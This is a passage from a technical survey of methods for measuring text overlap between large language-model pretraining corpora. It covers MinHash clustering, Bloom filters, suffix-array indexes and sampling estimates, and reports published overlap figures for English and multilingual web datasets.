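If two texts have 500 and 800 distinct n-grams and a Jaccard similarity of J = 0.625, they share 500 n-grams, so the longer text contains all of the shorter one's n-grams. But the pair must first become a candidate, and the chance of that at this similarity is about 28% with MixMinMatch's bands and 0.4% with Zyda-2's.

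### Clusters and chains

MinHash produces pairs of matching documents, but a team removing duplicates needs groups so it can keep one document from each. The usual method links every matching pair and treats each connected component (all the documents reachable from one another by following links) as a group. Alrashed and Orabona use this method, as do Tokpanov and colleagues.

However, a chain of similar documents can connect two that have nothing in common. For example, a blog's front page might display its nine latest posts, all of the same length. When a new post replaces the oldest, the old and new front pages share eight of ten posts, so their similarity is 0.8. After nine new posts, the front page has nothing in common with the original. If the program links each version to the next, all ten versions form one cluster, and deduplication removes nine of them from the corpus. Two links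 at 0.8 guarantee a similarity of at least 0.6 between the ends of the chain, but this minimum falls as the chain grows, and with nine links it is zero.

*Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) examined about 10,000 duplicate pairs from ROMIP, a collection of web documents. It found four false clusters of about 50 to 60 documents each, which it attributes to chains of this kind. Many other false pairs came from pages with similar framing. False clusters distort a count of pairs even more than a count of documents, because a cluster of 55 documents implies 1,485 pairs.

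A single false match can also join two large groups that are otherwise correct. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), which concerns matching database records, recommends comparing up to three representatives of each group before a merge and blocking the merge if any pair scores too low. For images, *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) describes building the full clusters and then cutting them where the links look wrong. The method in *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) guarantees a minimum similarity between every two documents in a cluster. However, it puts some similar documents in different clusters, and the result depends on the order in which the program reads the documents.

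*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) keeps one document from each set of documents that share a band. It never links these sets into clusters, because common boilerplate would create enormous ones.

Chains of matches can also inflate an overlap measurement. Suppose document A1 in corpus A resembles A2 in the same corpus, and A2 resembles B1 in corpus B. All three are in one cluster, so a count based on clusters treats A1 as shared even if nothing in corpus B resembles it. Counting only direct matches between the two corpora avoids this error.

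### Turning deduplication into a measure of overlap

To measure overlap, a researcher pools the corpora, labels every document with the corpus it came from and looks for near-duplicates as usual. Instead of deleting anything, the researcher keeps the pairs whose two documents have different labels. Near-duplicate containment is then

C(A, B) = (documents in A with at least one match in B) / (all documents in A)

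The same pairs also give C(B, A), but its numerator can differ from that of C(A, B) because one document in B may match thirty captures of the same page in A. The formula that converted the two Finnish containments into a Jaccard similarity doesn't work here, since it assumes that both containments have the same intersection. Counting each cluster as one item restores a single intersection but brings back the problem with chains.

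Alrashed and Orabona use nearly this procedure. They keep each document's corpus label, use only the links between different corpora, and record how many corpora each text appears in. They did this to select good training text, reasoning that a page kept by several independent teams is probably worth keeping, but the labels also show how much each pair of corpora overlaps.

Most published deduplication figures are harder to use because they show only how much text each corpus lost, and that depends on which corpus's copies the team kept. Suppose corpus A has 1,000 documents, corpus B has 200, and 100 of the documents are in both. Keeping A's copies removes 50% of B, while keeping B's copies removes 10% of A. Each percentage is the containment of the reduced corpus in the other one.

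With more than two corpora, the losses aren't comparable with one another. If the order of preference is A, B, C, then C loses everything it shares with A or B, while B loses only what it shares with A. Tokpanov and colleagues ranked FineWeb-Edu first, followed by DCLM, the earlier Zyda-1 corpus and the Common Crawl part of Dolma. FineWeb-Edu therefore lost no tokens in the comparison between datasets, regardless of how much of it is also in DCLM.

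Duplicates within a corpus also make it harder to measure how much text two corpora share. *SlimPajama-DC* (Shen, Tao et al., 2023) reports that the SlimPajama pipeline removed 63.76% of the bytes in RedPajama's own Common Crawl portion but only 6.85% of those in C4. The pipeline removed duplicates within and between sources together, so these percentages don't show how much the two sources share. C4's low figure could mean that it shares little text with the other sources, or that the pipeline usually kept the C4 copy of a shared document.

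A researcher can check how many near-duplicates a given setting misses by comparing every pair in a small sample. On their 3 million Common Crawl documents, Bore and colleagues found that a standard MinHash pipeline from IBM detected 92% of the near-duplicates that the full comparison found at a similarity of 0.7 or more. The pipeline took two hours, while the full comparison took five days. The full comparison also used signatures, so the 92% reflects pairs missed because of banding but not errors in the signatures.

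To measure the overlap between corpora A and B, a researcher can safely sample documents from A but has to search all of B. If the researcher instead takes a random 1% of each corpus, both documents in a matching pair will be in the samples only 0.01% of the time, and the corpora will appear almost unrelated.

### Cheaper ways to search

An ordinary LSH index has to store the bands of every document, which takes a lot of space. Khan and colleagues replaced it with Bloom filters, one for each band. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that start at zero. Adding a band sets a few of them to one, at positions that a set of hash functions determines. To look up another band, the program checks whether all of its positions are already set. The filter never misses a band that is present, but it sometimes reports one that isn't, because other bands happened to set the same bits. If each filter has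 a false-positive rate of p, the rate across all b bands is

1 − (1 − p)^b

With nine bands and p = 0.00001, LSHBloom adds fewer than one false match per 10,000 documents. On a set of 39 million academic papers, it took three hours and 11 GB of disk space, compared with more than 37 hours and 200 GB for the ordinary index. In tests with known duplicates, its accuracy was within 1% of ordinary MinHash's.

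Bloom filters don't record which document a band came from, so LSHBloom can't label matches by corpus, check them or group them. A researcher could still use it to estimate containment by filling the filters with corpus A and then looking up each document in B without adding it. The share of B's documents that match is an estimate of C(B, A), and swapping the corpora gives an estimate of C(A, B).

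Another limitation is that the user has to choose the size of the filters in advance. Yang and colleagues at Zyphra, the company behind Zyda-2, found that LSHBloom's false positives increased once a corpus outgrew the planned size. Their own system, PUFFER, stores the bands exactly, in sorted files on disk. It indexed a billion documents in 1.75 hours, and they measured it as 11 times faster than LSHBloom. That test used artificial data and left out the time needed to compute signatures, which is most of LSHBloom's running time, so the advantage over a whole run would be smaller. PUFFER also processed about 2.5 billion real documents from start to finish in around five hours on eight machines.

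PUFFER is better suited to measuring overlap because each file is labeled with its source dataset. The system merges files over time to speed up searches, but users can mark a dataset as protected to keep it separate. They could then check a new corpus against each protected dataset.

FOLD, a system by Bore and colleagues, instead connects each document to its nearest neighbours in a graph and searches by moving from neighbour to neighbour. At 30 million documents, it was up to eight times faster than the systems they compared it with, and it found 94% to 97% of the duplicates the IBM pipeline found. In their tests, FOLD returned only the four closest matches for each document. That is enough to decide whether to delete a page, but if one corpus contains many copies of the page, those copies could take all four places and exclude a match from another corpus. FOLD, PUFFER and LSHBloom all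 rely on Jaccard similarity, so at a threshold of 0.8 they would also miss the match between the 500-word and 800-word versions of the bridge article.

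## Measuring shared passages with n-grams

Two web pages can share several paragraphs and still be too different for MinHash to match them. News sites run the same agency story with their own additions, blogs quote long passages, software pages reproduce the same licence, and shops fill in one template for thousands of products. Searching for shared n-grams finds these shared passages even when the rest of the pages differ. It would also match the 500-word and 800-word versions of the bridge article.

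In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues searched several corpora for near-duplicate documents and repeated passages. In C4, 3.0% of documents had a near-duplicate, but 7.2% of tokens were in a passage of at least 50 tokens that appeared elsewhere in the corpus. For RealNews, a collection of news articles from Common Crawl, the figures were 13.6% and 19.4%. One 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times in C4.

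### Distinct n-grams and occurrences

Let G(A) be the set of distinct n-grams in corpus A, and let c_A(g) be the number of times the n-gram g occurs in A. A researcher can measure how much of A is also in B by counting each distinct n-gram once:

D(A, B) = |G(A) ∩ G(B)| / |G(A)|

or by counting every occurrence:

O(A, B) = (sum of c_A(g) for every g in both A and B) / (sum of c_A(g) for every g in A)

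Both are forms of containment. They depend on whether an n-gram occurs in B, not on how often.

Boilerplate inflates O. Suppose A consists of 1,000 blog posts, each with 100 n-grams of its own and the same footer of 10 n-grams. B contains the footer but none of the posts' other n-grams. Then D is 10/100,010, or 0.01%, while O is 10,000/110,000, or 9.1%. Adding one of the posts to B raises D elevenfold, to 0.11%, but raises O only to 9.2%.

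The wedding sentence has the same effect on a larger scale. Its 52 ten-word n-grams account for about 3.2 million occurrences in C4. Elazar and colleagues found that a row of ten question marks occurs 9 million times in the same corpus. A model trains on every copy, so O is closer to the share of training text that two models have in common. D is better for judging how much varied content they share. Both are worth reporting because a large gap between them suggests that much of the overlap is boilerplate.

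### Choosing the length

Short n-grams often match by chance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) compared text from The Pile's validation set with the training set, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the validation text. At half of the positions in the validation text, at least the preceding six tokens also occurred as a sequence in the training set, so a six-token match is very weak evidence of copying. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an essay by infini-gram's developer, gives the example "has been involved in philanthropy", which could come from a biography of almost anyone.

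Longer n-grams are much more distinctive. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) found that in a large part of The Pile, 79% of 10-character sequences also occurred elsewhere, compared with 7.5% of 25-character sequences and 1.6% of 50-character ones.

But long n-grams can miss passages with small edits. If every dth word in B's copy of a passage is changed, the share of n-grams that still match is 1 − n/d, or zero once n reaches d. With one change every 20 words, 75% of 5-grams and 35% of 13-grams still match, but no 50-grams do. Long n-grams can also miss pages built from the same template. Lee and colleagues show two C4 pages advertising flights, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. The wording is the same apart from the places, dates and numbers, yet the longest run of words in common is 13. Their 50-token search could not match these pages, but their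 MinHash search did.

A high minimum passage length also excludes short documents. In a benchmark of single news sentences, Lee and colleagues found that 4.9% of documents had near-duplicates but only 0.8% of tokens were in repeated passages, because 90% of the documents had fewer than 50 tokens.

A measure of overlap does not need a fixed n. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) compares passages from reading experiments with The Pile and OpenWebText. For each passage, it records the longest token sequence that also occurs in the corpus and how often that sequence occurs. A long match that occurs once or twice is likely to be a copy or quotation, while one that occurs thousands of times is probably boilerplate.

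### Bloom filters and Data Portraits

A Bloom filter, the row of bits that LSHBloom uses to store bands, can store n-grams instead. It can tell a researcher whether an n-gram is in the corpus, but not how often or where. If the filter has m bits and k hash functions and holds N n-grams, the probability that it wrongly reports a match is

p ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

Here e^(−kN/m) is the chance that a particular bit is still zero after adding all N n-grams. The expression in brackets is therefore the chance that the bit is one, and a false positive occurs when all k bits checked for an absent n-gram are one. The false positive rate is lowest when k is about 0.69 · m/N.

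Marone and Van Durme built such a filter for The Pile with about 14 bits per n-gram. With ten hash functions, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.12%, close to the 0.1% they chose. The filter is 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text. They estimate that a 0.01% rate would need 36 GB and a 1% rate 18 GB.

The filter is this small because Marone and Van Durme cut each document into consecutive 50-character blocks and stored only those, rather than every n-gram. To check a new text, their program looks up every overlapping 50-character sequence in it. A copied passage of at least 99 characters (2n − 1 for n = 50) must contain a complete block, so the program will find it. It can miss a shorter passage that crosses the boundary between two blocks. The program treats a chain of matches exactly 50 characters apart as one longer passage. False chains are very unlikely, since the probability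 of three false matches in a row is about one in a billion.

Marone and Van Durme tested the filter on New York Times articles published three years after The Pile was finished. They found no chains, and the false-positive rate was 0.07%. A few matches were genuine, including one on the name of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, so even 50 characters can match by coincidence.

False positives matter most when the overlap is small. If the true share of matching n-grams is q and the filter's false positive rate is p, the measured share averages q + (1 − q)p. With p = 0.1%, a true overlap of 20% is measured as 20.08%, but one of 0.05% is measured as about 0.15%.

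Marone and Van Durme also defined a measure called expected overlap for a set of documents T:

expected overlap = (sum of the longest chain in each document) / (sum of the matches expected if each document were in the corpus in full)

Both sums count 50-character blocks. A 1,000-character document would contain 19 or 20 complete blocks if it were fully copied. If its longest chain has only five blocks, it adds 5 to the numerator and about 19 to the denominator. The team applied this measure to datasets used to test language models. Expected overlap with The Pile was 40% for XSum's one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and about 4% for summaries of Reddit posts. Many of the Reddit summaries are too short to guarantee a match, so 4% is a minimum.

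The 40% is roughly the share of the XSum summaries' text covered by the longest match in each. It doesn't mean that 40% of the summaries are in The Pile. Elazar and colleagues found only 3.3% of XSum in The Pile with a stricter test, which requires all of an example's input fields to appear together in one document. Expected overlap can also be too low for long web pages, because it counts only the longest copied passage in each document.

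### Suffix arrays

A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the suffix that runs from that position to the end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". They start at positions 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, and these numbers are the suffix array.

Positions where the same passage begins are next to each other in this list, so a program can find every repeated passage by going through the list once and checking whether neighbouring entries start with the same 50 tokens. To compare two corpora, a researcher would join them into one text, record which corpus each position came from, and look for groups of matching entries that include positions from both.

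Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison between the training and validation sets of each corpus. They found that 1.4% of validation tokens in C4 and 3.4% in RealNews were in passages that also occurred in the training set. The shares of validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training set were higher, at 4.6% for C4 and 14.4% for RealNews. Passage matching gave a higher figure than near-duplicate matching within the training sets but a lower one here, so neither method's result can be used as an upper or lower limit for the other's.

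A suffix array gives no false positives, but a single changed character ends a match. The array also takes a lot of space. Marone and Van Durme put the one for C4 at 1.65 TB, about twice the size of the text.

The Allen Institute for AI has used suffix arrays on much larger corpora despite the resources they require. For OLMo 3, infini-gram's developer removed repeated passages of at least 500 characters from a Common Crawl dataset of 10 trillion tokens. This removed 14% of the text, even though exact duplicates were already gone.

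### Indexes that anyone can search

Infini-gram keeps a suffix array on disk so people can search the same corpus repeatedly. It uses two bytes per token for the text and five for the suffix array. All occurrences of a sequence are next to each other in the array, so the program counts them by finding the first and last and subtracting their positions. Liu and colleagues report that this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the sequence is. The index for RedPajama took about two days to build on one large machine.

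At seven bytes per token, an index of DCLM-Baseline needs about 30 TB. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 7.5 TB with an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array. The FM-index keeps only one in every 32 entries of the array, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the program can work out the other entries. This makes searches slower. Counting a string of up to 10 characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, but counting a string of 1,000 characters in DCLM-Baseline takes 25 seconds.

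Infini-gram only finds sequences that begin and end at token boundaries. Infini-gram mini searches the raw characters, so it can also find sequences that begin or end inside a token, but it treats "Bridge" and "bridge" as different words.

The table combines the main corpora listed on the *API Endpoint* pages of infini-gram and infini-gram mini. The token counts come from Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits text into more pieces than the word counter Elazar and colleagues used, so C4 has 198 billion tokens here and 154 billion in their count.

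| Corpus | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) | Text (TB) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 pretraining mix | 3,081 | 4,575 | – | infini-gram |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2,948 | 4,342 | 16.7 | Both |
| Dolma 1.7 | 3,403 | 2,605 | – | infini-gram |
| RedPajama | 931 | 1,386 | – | infini-gram |
| The Pile, training set | 211 | 383 | 1.3 | Both |
| C4 | 365 | 198 | – | infini-gram |
| Seven Common Crawl snapshots, January–July 2025 | 18,485 | – | 65.1 | infini-gram mini |

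Neither page lists RefinedWeb or FineWeb. Researchers could still search DCLM-Baseline for text from FineWeb documents, but they would have to build a FineWeb index to measure the overlap in the other direction.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a system that searches FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and can find matches with substituted, added or missing words. The system combines a suffix array with word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. It builds possible variants of a search phrase word by word and drops any that don't occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of variants manageable. It completes 95% of searches in less than 0.28 seconds.

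This could recover edited copies that an exact search misses. However, the index takes up 21.6 TB, and the public demo covers only about 100 billion tokens of English. A loose match also isn't necessarily a copy. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62, but a sports report that swapped one for the other would describe a different result. A researcher measuring shared text would have to set the similarity threshold fairly high and check a sample of matches by hand.

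### Estimating overlap from a sample

With an index of the whole of B, a researcher only needs a random sample of documents from A. Xu and colleagues used a suitable score for each text d, which they applied to benchmark questions:

η_d = (50-character sequences in d that occur in B) / (all 50-character sequences checked in d)

A new sequence started at every word. The average of η_d over the sample estimates the share of a typical document in A that also occurs in B. Dividing the total number of matches by the total number of sequences checked gives long documents more weight and estimates O(A, B).

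Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 documents of equal length from A and checks 400 sequences in each. All the sequences in 100 of the documents occur in B, as do half of those in another 100, and the other 800 documents have no matches. The estimated overlap is 15%. The scores have a standard deviation s of 0.32, so a 95% confidence interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 · s/√1,000 = 0.15 ± 0.02

or 13% to 17%. It would be a mistake to treat the 400,000 sequences as independent, since sequences from the same document tend to match or fail together. Doing so would give an interval of about ±0.1 percentage points, some 18 times too narrow.

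For the same reason, checking fewer sequences per document reduces precision very little. With 25 random sequences from each document, the interval would still be about ±2 points, and at infini-gram's average speed the searches would take about eight minutes instead of more than two hours. The time saved is better used to sample more documents. When documents vary in length, the interval for O(A, B) should be calculated with a formula for ratios or by repeatedly resampling whole documents.

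Xu and colleagues' results for SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia passages, show how much the choice of B can matter. They sampled 1,000 passages and counted a passage as present in a corpus if it scored at least 80%. They found 40.1% of the passages in DCLM-Baseline, 2.7% in the January 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and 33.0% in the February one. The 95% intervals are roughly ±3, ±1 and ±3 points, so sampling error can't explain the difference between January and February, but a single site that hosts the whole test could.

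If no document in the sample matches, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. A common rule is to use 3 divided by the sample size as the upper 95% limit instead. None of the 1,000 questions sampled from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, reached the 80% score in DCLM-Baseline, so the true share is probably below 0.3%.

Confidence intervals don't cover errors in the matching itself. Xu and colleagues used a language model to review the high-scoring benchmark questions, and it classified 1% to 3% of them as false matches, depending on the corpus. One was "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in an unrelated list of sentences. Matching can also miss edited copies, which is probably a larger error for web pages that two teams extracted with different software.

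A random sample also includes boilerplate in proportion to how often it occurs, so it estimates O rather than D. If A has an index too, the researcher can look up c_A(g) for each sampled n-gram g and weight it by 1/c_A(g). The weighted share of matches then estimates D(A, B), because the weights cancel out the higher chance of sampling frequent n-grams.

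## How many documents the open corpora share

Most pairs of large English corpora have no published count of shared documents. The existing measurements come from merged datasets, corpora in other languages and single Common Crawl snapshots, and many report only how much of one corpus appears in the other, not the reverse.

The table below collects the main figures. FineWeb has two educational subsets, FineWeb-Edu with 1.3 trillion tokens and the less selective FineWeb-Edu-score-2 with 5.4 trillion. CulturaX, HPLT 2.0 and FineWeb-2 are multilingual web corpora, and Sangraha covers Indian languages. A blank cell means the source gives no figure for that direction.

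| Corpus A | Corpus B | A in B | B in A | Match | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | FineWeb-Edu-score-2 | 13% | | MinHash, about 0.85 | Tokens | Tokpanov and colleagues |
| Zyda-1 | The two corpora above | 11% | | MinHash, about 0.85 | Tokens | Tokpanov and colleagues |
| Dolma 1.7, Common Crawl part | The three corpora above | 20% | | MinHash, about 0.85 | Tokens | Tokpanov and colleagues |
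| RedPajama | C4 | 50% | | Exact text | Unique documents | Elazar and colleagues |
| mC4-Fi (Finnish) | CC-Fi | 65% | 29% | Web address | Addresses | Luukkonen and colleagues |
| C4 (Arabic) | CulturaX | at least 20% | at least 13% | MinHash, 0.8 | Documents | Alrashed and Orabona |
| FineWeb-2 (Turkish) | HPLT 2.0 | at least 15% | at least 13% | MinHash, 0.8 | Documents | Alrashed and Orabona |
| CulturaX (Hindi) | Sangraha, unverified part | at least 15% | at least 17% | MinHash, 0.8 | Documents | Alrashed and Orabona |
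| RefinedGAW web pages | Three German corpora together | 5% | | MinHash candidates, unchecked | Documents | Idahl and colleagues |

The percentages for Tokpanov and colleagues and for Alrashed and Orabona come from dividing the counts they print.

Overlap is low where one corpus draws on sources that the other lacks. RefinedGAW contains PDFs from German university sites, and 9% of them have a candidate match in the three German corpora. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a multilingual collection of openly licensed text that goes beyond web crawls. In a check against the top 1,000 domains in FineWeb, under 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped. This check could miss overlap among smaller sites.

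### The five main English corpora

Each entry in the next table gives the share of the row's corpus that is also in the column's corpus. Only four of the 20 directed pairs among C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb, Dolma and DCLM have an entry.

| | C4 | RefinedWeb | FineWeb | Dolma | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C4** | – | | | used as a source | |
| **RefinedWeb** | | – | | | about 10%, reproduction only |
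| **FineWeb** | | | – | | |
| **Dolma** | | | | – | |
| **DCLM** | | 100%, reproduction only | at least 13% | | – |

Only the 13% comes from comparing texts, and it is a minimum because the comparison used FineWeb-Edu-score-2, a subset of FineWeb. The other three entries follow from how the teams built the corpora. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that DCLM-Baseline is the top-scoring 10% of documents in the DCLM team's own reproduction of RefinedWeb. All of DCLM-Baseline is therefore in that reproduction, but the 100% doesn't apply to the original RefinedWeb corpus, which is far smaller at 600 billion tokens.

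The most conspicuous missing measurement is the overlap between FineWeb and RefinedWeb. The FineWeb paper compares the benchmark scores of models trained on each corpus. Penedo and colleagues found that their data matched RefinedWeb's performance once they removed duplicates within each snapshot. Two corpora can produce equally good models without sharing any pages, so this result is not evidence of shared documents. Alrashed and Orabona nevertheless credit the FineWeb team with analysing the overlap and finding significant shared content.

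C4 and FineWeb would be a good pair to measure first. C4 comes from the 2019-18 snapshot, which is also one of the 96 snapshots in FineWeb. Both teams started from the same captures for that snapshot, so any mismatch there would have to come from extraction, filtering or deduplication. Penedo and colleagues applied C4's filters to their own extraction of this snapshot, but they again compared model scores rather than document overlap.

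### What Zyda-2 removed

The largest text comparison between English corpora is a by-product of building Zyda-2. Tokpanov and colleagues expected many duplicates because their source datasets all derive mostly from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates across the datasets cut about 11% of the tokens and 13% of the documents. DCLM fell from 3.85 to 3.35 trillion tokens, the Common Crawl part of Dolma from 1.21 to 0.97 trillion, and Zyda-1 from 1.06 to 0.94 trillion. (The paper's table labels these numbers as billions, but its text makes clear that they are trillions.)

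The team ranked FineWeb-Edu-score-2 above DCLM, so DCLM's 13% loss is an estimate of how much of DCLM is also in FineWeb-Edu-score-2. Dolma ranked last and lost every document that matched any of the other three corpora. Its 20% loss could come almost entirely from matches with DCLM or almost entirely from matches with Zyda-1, and it may be the highest of the three losses only because Dolma was compared with the most corpora.

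The overall 11% is harder to interpret because the team searched for duplicates in the 5.4-trillion-token version of FineWeb-Edu but calculated the total with the 1.3-trillion-token version, which it extracted afterwards. Counting the larger version in the total would lower the figure to roughly 7.5%. Some of the text removed from DCLM is also missing from the finished Zyda-2. If a DCLM page matched a FineWeb-Edu page with an educational score of 2, the team deleted the DCLM copy as a duplicate and later deleted the FineWeb-Edu copy for its low score.

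All three losses are probably underestimates because the strict threshold misses less exact copies. Such copies are likely to be common between DCLM and FineWeb because their teams used different text extractors.

### Repeated text inside a corpus

According to Tokpanov and colleagues, keeping only one document from each group of near-duplicates within DCLM or FineWeb-Edu would remove about 80% of that corpus.

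In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) estimate how much distinct text each corpus contains. For comparison, they include their own corpus, which they built at NVIDIA from 99 Common Crawl snapshots.

| Corpus | All tokens (trillions) | Distinct tokens (trillions) | Average copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu-score-2 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
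| Nemotron-CC, without synthetic text | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1 |

The copies remain because the teams deduplicated each corpus in parts. Zyphra explains that the DCLM team split its data into ten parts and deduplicated each one separately, so a page can survive up to ten times. In FineWeb, a page can similarly survive once per snapshot. In both corpora, groups of more than about 100 duplicates are much rarer than smaller ones, but DCLM has one group of nearly a million documents, which come from a template about whether a website is safe or a scam. Zyda-1 and the Common Crawl part of Dolma have few internal duplicates because their developers deduplicated each corpus as a whole.

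These copies make it unclear how much of DCLM's distinct text the 13% represents. The removed documents contain about 0.5 trillion tokens, and DCLM has about 1 trillion distinct tokens. If each removed document was the only copy of its text, about half of DCLM's distinct text was also in FineWeb-Edu-score-2. If the removed documents had as many copies as the average DCLM document, the share is 13%, and if they had more, it is lower.

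Both shares are useful, for the same reasons as counts of n-gram occurrences and of distinct n-grams. A comparison that keeps the copies in one corpus but removes them from the other measures neither share.

### Overlap between snapshots

Most duplicates in FineWeb come from pages that Common Crawl captured repeatedly. Deduplicating the snapshots separately left 20 trillion tokens, while deduplicating them together left 4 trillion, so a text that survived deduplication appeared in about five snapshots on average.

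Other ways of counting give similar results. Starting from the 20 trillion tokens, Penedo and colleagues kept only one document for each web address, which removed 71.5% of the tokens. In a separate test, they kept only one copy of each three-line passage, ignoring differences in numbers, which removed 80.9%. Address matching found the least repetition, as expected if some of the repeated text appears at more than one address.

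An experiment on the 2013-48 snapshot allows a more direct estimate. Penedo and colleagues worked backwards from the newest snapshot and deleted every document that matched one they had already processed. Only 31 billion tokens of 2013-48 remained. They then removed the duplicates within the 460 billion tokens they had deleted from that snapshot, which left 171 billion.

More than four-fifths of the text in the 2013-48 snapshot had a near-duplicate in at least one later crawl. If all 171 billion deleted tokens matched later snapshots, the share was 85% (171 of 202 billion distinct tokens). Some of the deleted documents may instead have been extra copies of pages that survived. If every surviving page had such a copy among the deleted tokens, the share would be 82% (140 of 171 billion). Both figures treat copies as equal in length and ignore chains of matches.

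The near-zero similarities that Common Crawl reports between its snapshots are consistent with this. They rely on strict content digests and compare two snapshots at a time, while the figures of 82% to 85% come from comparing one snapshot with all the later ones. A page that the crawler revisits only once in ten years raises those figures but hardly affects the pairwise similarities.

The result for 2013-48 also means that using different snapshots does little to guarantee different text. If one team trained only on 2013-48 and another trained only on all later snapshots, the second team's data would include most of the first team's text, provided both kept the same pages.

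Hugging Face suggests that pages without a match in any other snapshot may be of lower quality. In the 2013-48 experiment, a model trained on the text that was kept did worse than one trained on the text that was deleted, and the kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Fang and colleagues found something similar in DCLM, where removing duplicates before drawing a training sample lowered the average score on 22 tasks from 44.4 to 41.7. They conclude that DCLM documents with many copies tend to be of higher quality. Quality filters are therefore likely to favour pages that other corpora also have.

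### Arabic, Turkish and Hindi

Alrashed and Orabona's MixMinMatch project gives the most detailed account of overlap between several corpora. They merged seven corpora in Arabic, five in Turkish and six in Hindi, applied their own quality filters, and then removed near-duplicates from each merged collection. This cut 40.9% of the Arabic tokens, 45.4% of the Turkish and 41.5% of the Hindi. (The paper prints an average of 39.8%, which can't be right for these three languages.)

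The next table shows how many billions of tokens of the remaining text occurred in only one corpus and how many occurred in several. Each text counts once, however many copies it had.

| Found in | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corpus only | 123.8 | 111.7 | 49.0 |
| Two | 28.9 | 26.0 | 10.9 |
| Three | 16.4 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| Four | 7.1 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Five | 1.3 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Six | 0.03 | – | 0.2 |

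About two-thirds of the distinct text in each language was in only one corpus. This is consistent with removals of more than 40%, because a text found in five corpora accounts for four removed copies but counts only once in the table.

Some of the removed Arabic text was duplicated within a single source, although Alrashed and Orabona describe the removed text as duplicated between sources. If each additional corpus contributed one copy of equal length, copies in different corpora would account for about 72% of the removed Arabic tokens, 76% of the Turkish and 92% of the Hindi, and repetition within individual corpora would account for the rest.

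The paper also reports each corpus's survival rate, the share of its documents left after deduplication, as a measure of unique content. The rate measures this poorly because the program kept whichever copy came first in a fixed order of corpora, which favours the corpora early in that order. A better measure is the share of each corpus's documents that had a match in another corpus. The table gives both as percentages. The second is a minimum, since the counts appear to include each group of duplicates only once per corpus.

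| Corpus | Arabic: survived / matched | Turkish: survived / matched | Hindi: survived / matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-2 | 56 / 56 | 60 / 52 | 79 / 56 |
| CulturaX | 65 / 51 | 55 / 52 | 60 / 77 |
| C4 | 60 / 53 | 53 / 54 | 51 / 58 |
| HPLT 2.0 | 53 / 37 | 54 / 37 | 52 / 53 |
| ArabicWeb24 | 94 / 28 | – | – |
| ClusterLab | 56 / 3 | – | – |
| FinePDFs | 98 / 1 | – | – |
| VNGRS-Web | – | 54 / 49 | – |
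| Sangraha, unverified | – | – | 54 / 79 |
| Sangraha, verified | – | – | 53 / 16 |

The share of a corpus's documents that survive deduplication can be a misleading measure of its overlap with other corpora. ArabicWeb24 kept 94% of its documents, yet at least 28% of them had a match elsewhere, so it was presumably processed early. ClusterLab lost 44%, but the matches with other corpora amount to only 3% of its documents, so nearly all its losses must have been internal duplicates. FinePDFs, which comes from PDFs rather than web pages, is the only Arabic corpus that looks distinctive by both its survival rate and its matches with other corpora.

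The paper gives only partial counts for individual pairs of corpora. It counts 9.16 billion Arabic tokens shared by C4 and CulturaX, the largest count for any Arabic pair. But the ten Arabic pairs add up to 28.7 billion tokens, almost the same as the amount found in only two corpora, so each pair's count seems to leave out text that a third corpus also has. The first table in this section therefore marks these pairs "at least". Based on the 8.9 million shared documents counted for C4 and CulturaX, at least 20% of Arabic C4 is in CulturaX, and the true share could be much higher.

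Alrashed and Orabona argue that agreement between corpora is a sign of quality. This relies on the teams being independent, but some of the corpora are closely related. Alrashed and Orabona mention that CulturaX is a cleaned merger of mC4 and OSCAR, and the "C4" in their study must be mC4, since the original C4 is English. A page in both C4 and CulturaX may be there because the mC4 team chose to include it and CulturaX's cleaning didn't remove it.

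Treating C4 and CulturaX as a single source would reduce the text found in two or more corpora by 17% in Arabic, 9% in Turkish and 5% in Hindi. The Hindi count has another problem because it treats the verified and unverified parts of Sangraha as two of its six corpora. The unverified part also shares 4.05 billion tokens with CulturaX and no other corpus. That is over a third of the Hindi text found in exactly two corpora, so a common origin seems likely.

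The corpora still overlap a great deal after these corrections, but the overlap is weaker evidence that many teams chose the same pages independently. FineWeb-2, HPLT 2.0, CulturaX and C4 all filter Common Crawl, so even the teams that made their own choices selected from much the same pages.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 20% could be surprisingly high or surprisingly low, depending on how selective the two teams were. Suppose both start with the same N documents. Team A keeps a fraction p, team B keeps a fraction q, and neither's choice depends on the other's. On average both keep pqN documents, so the expected containment of A in B is

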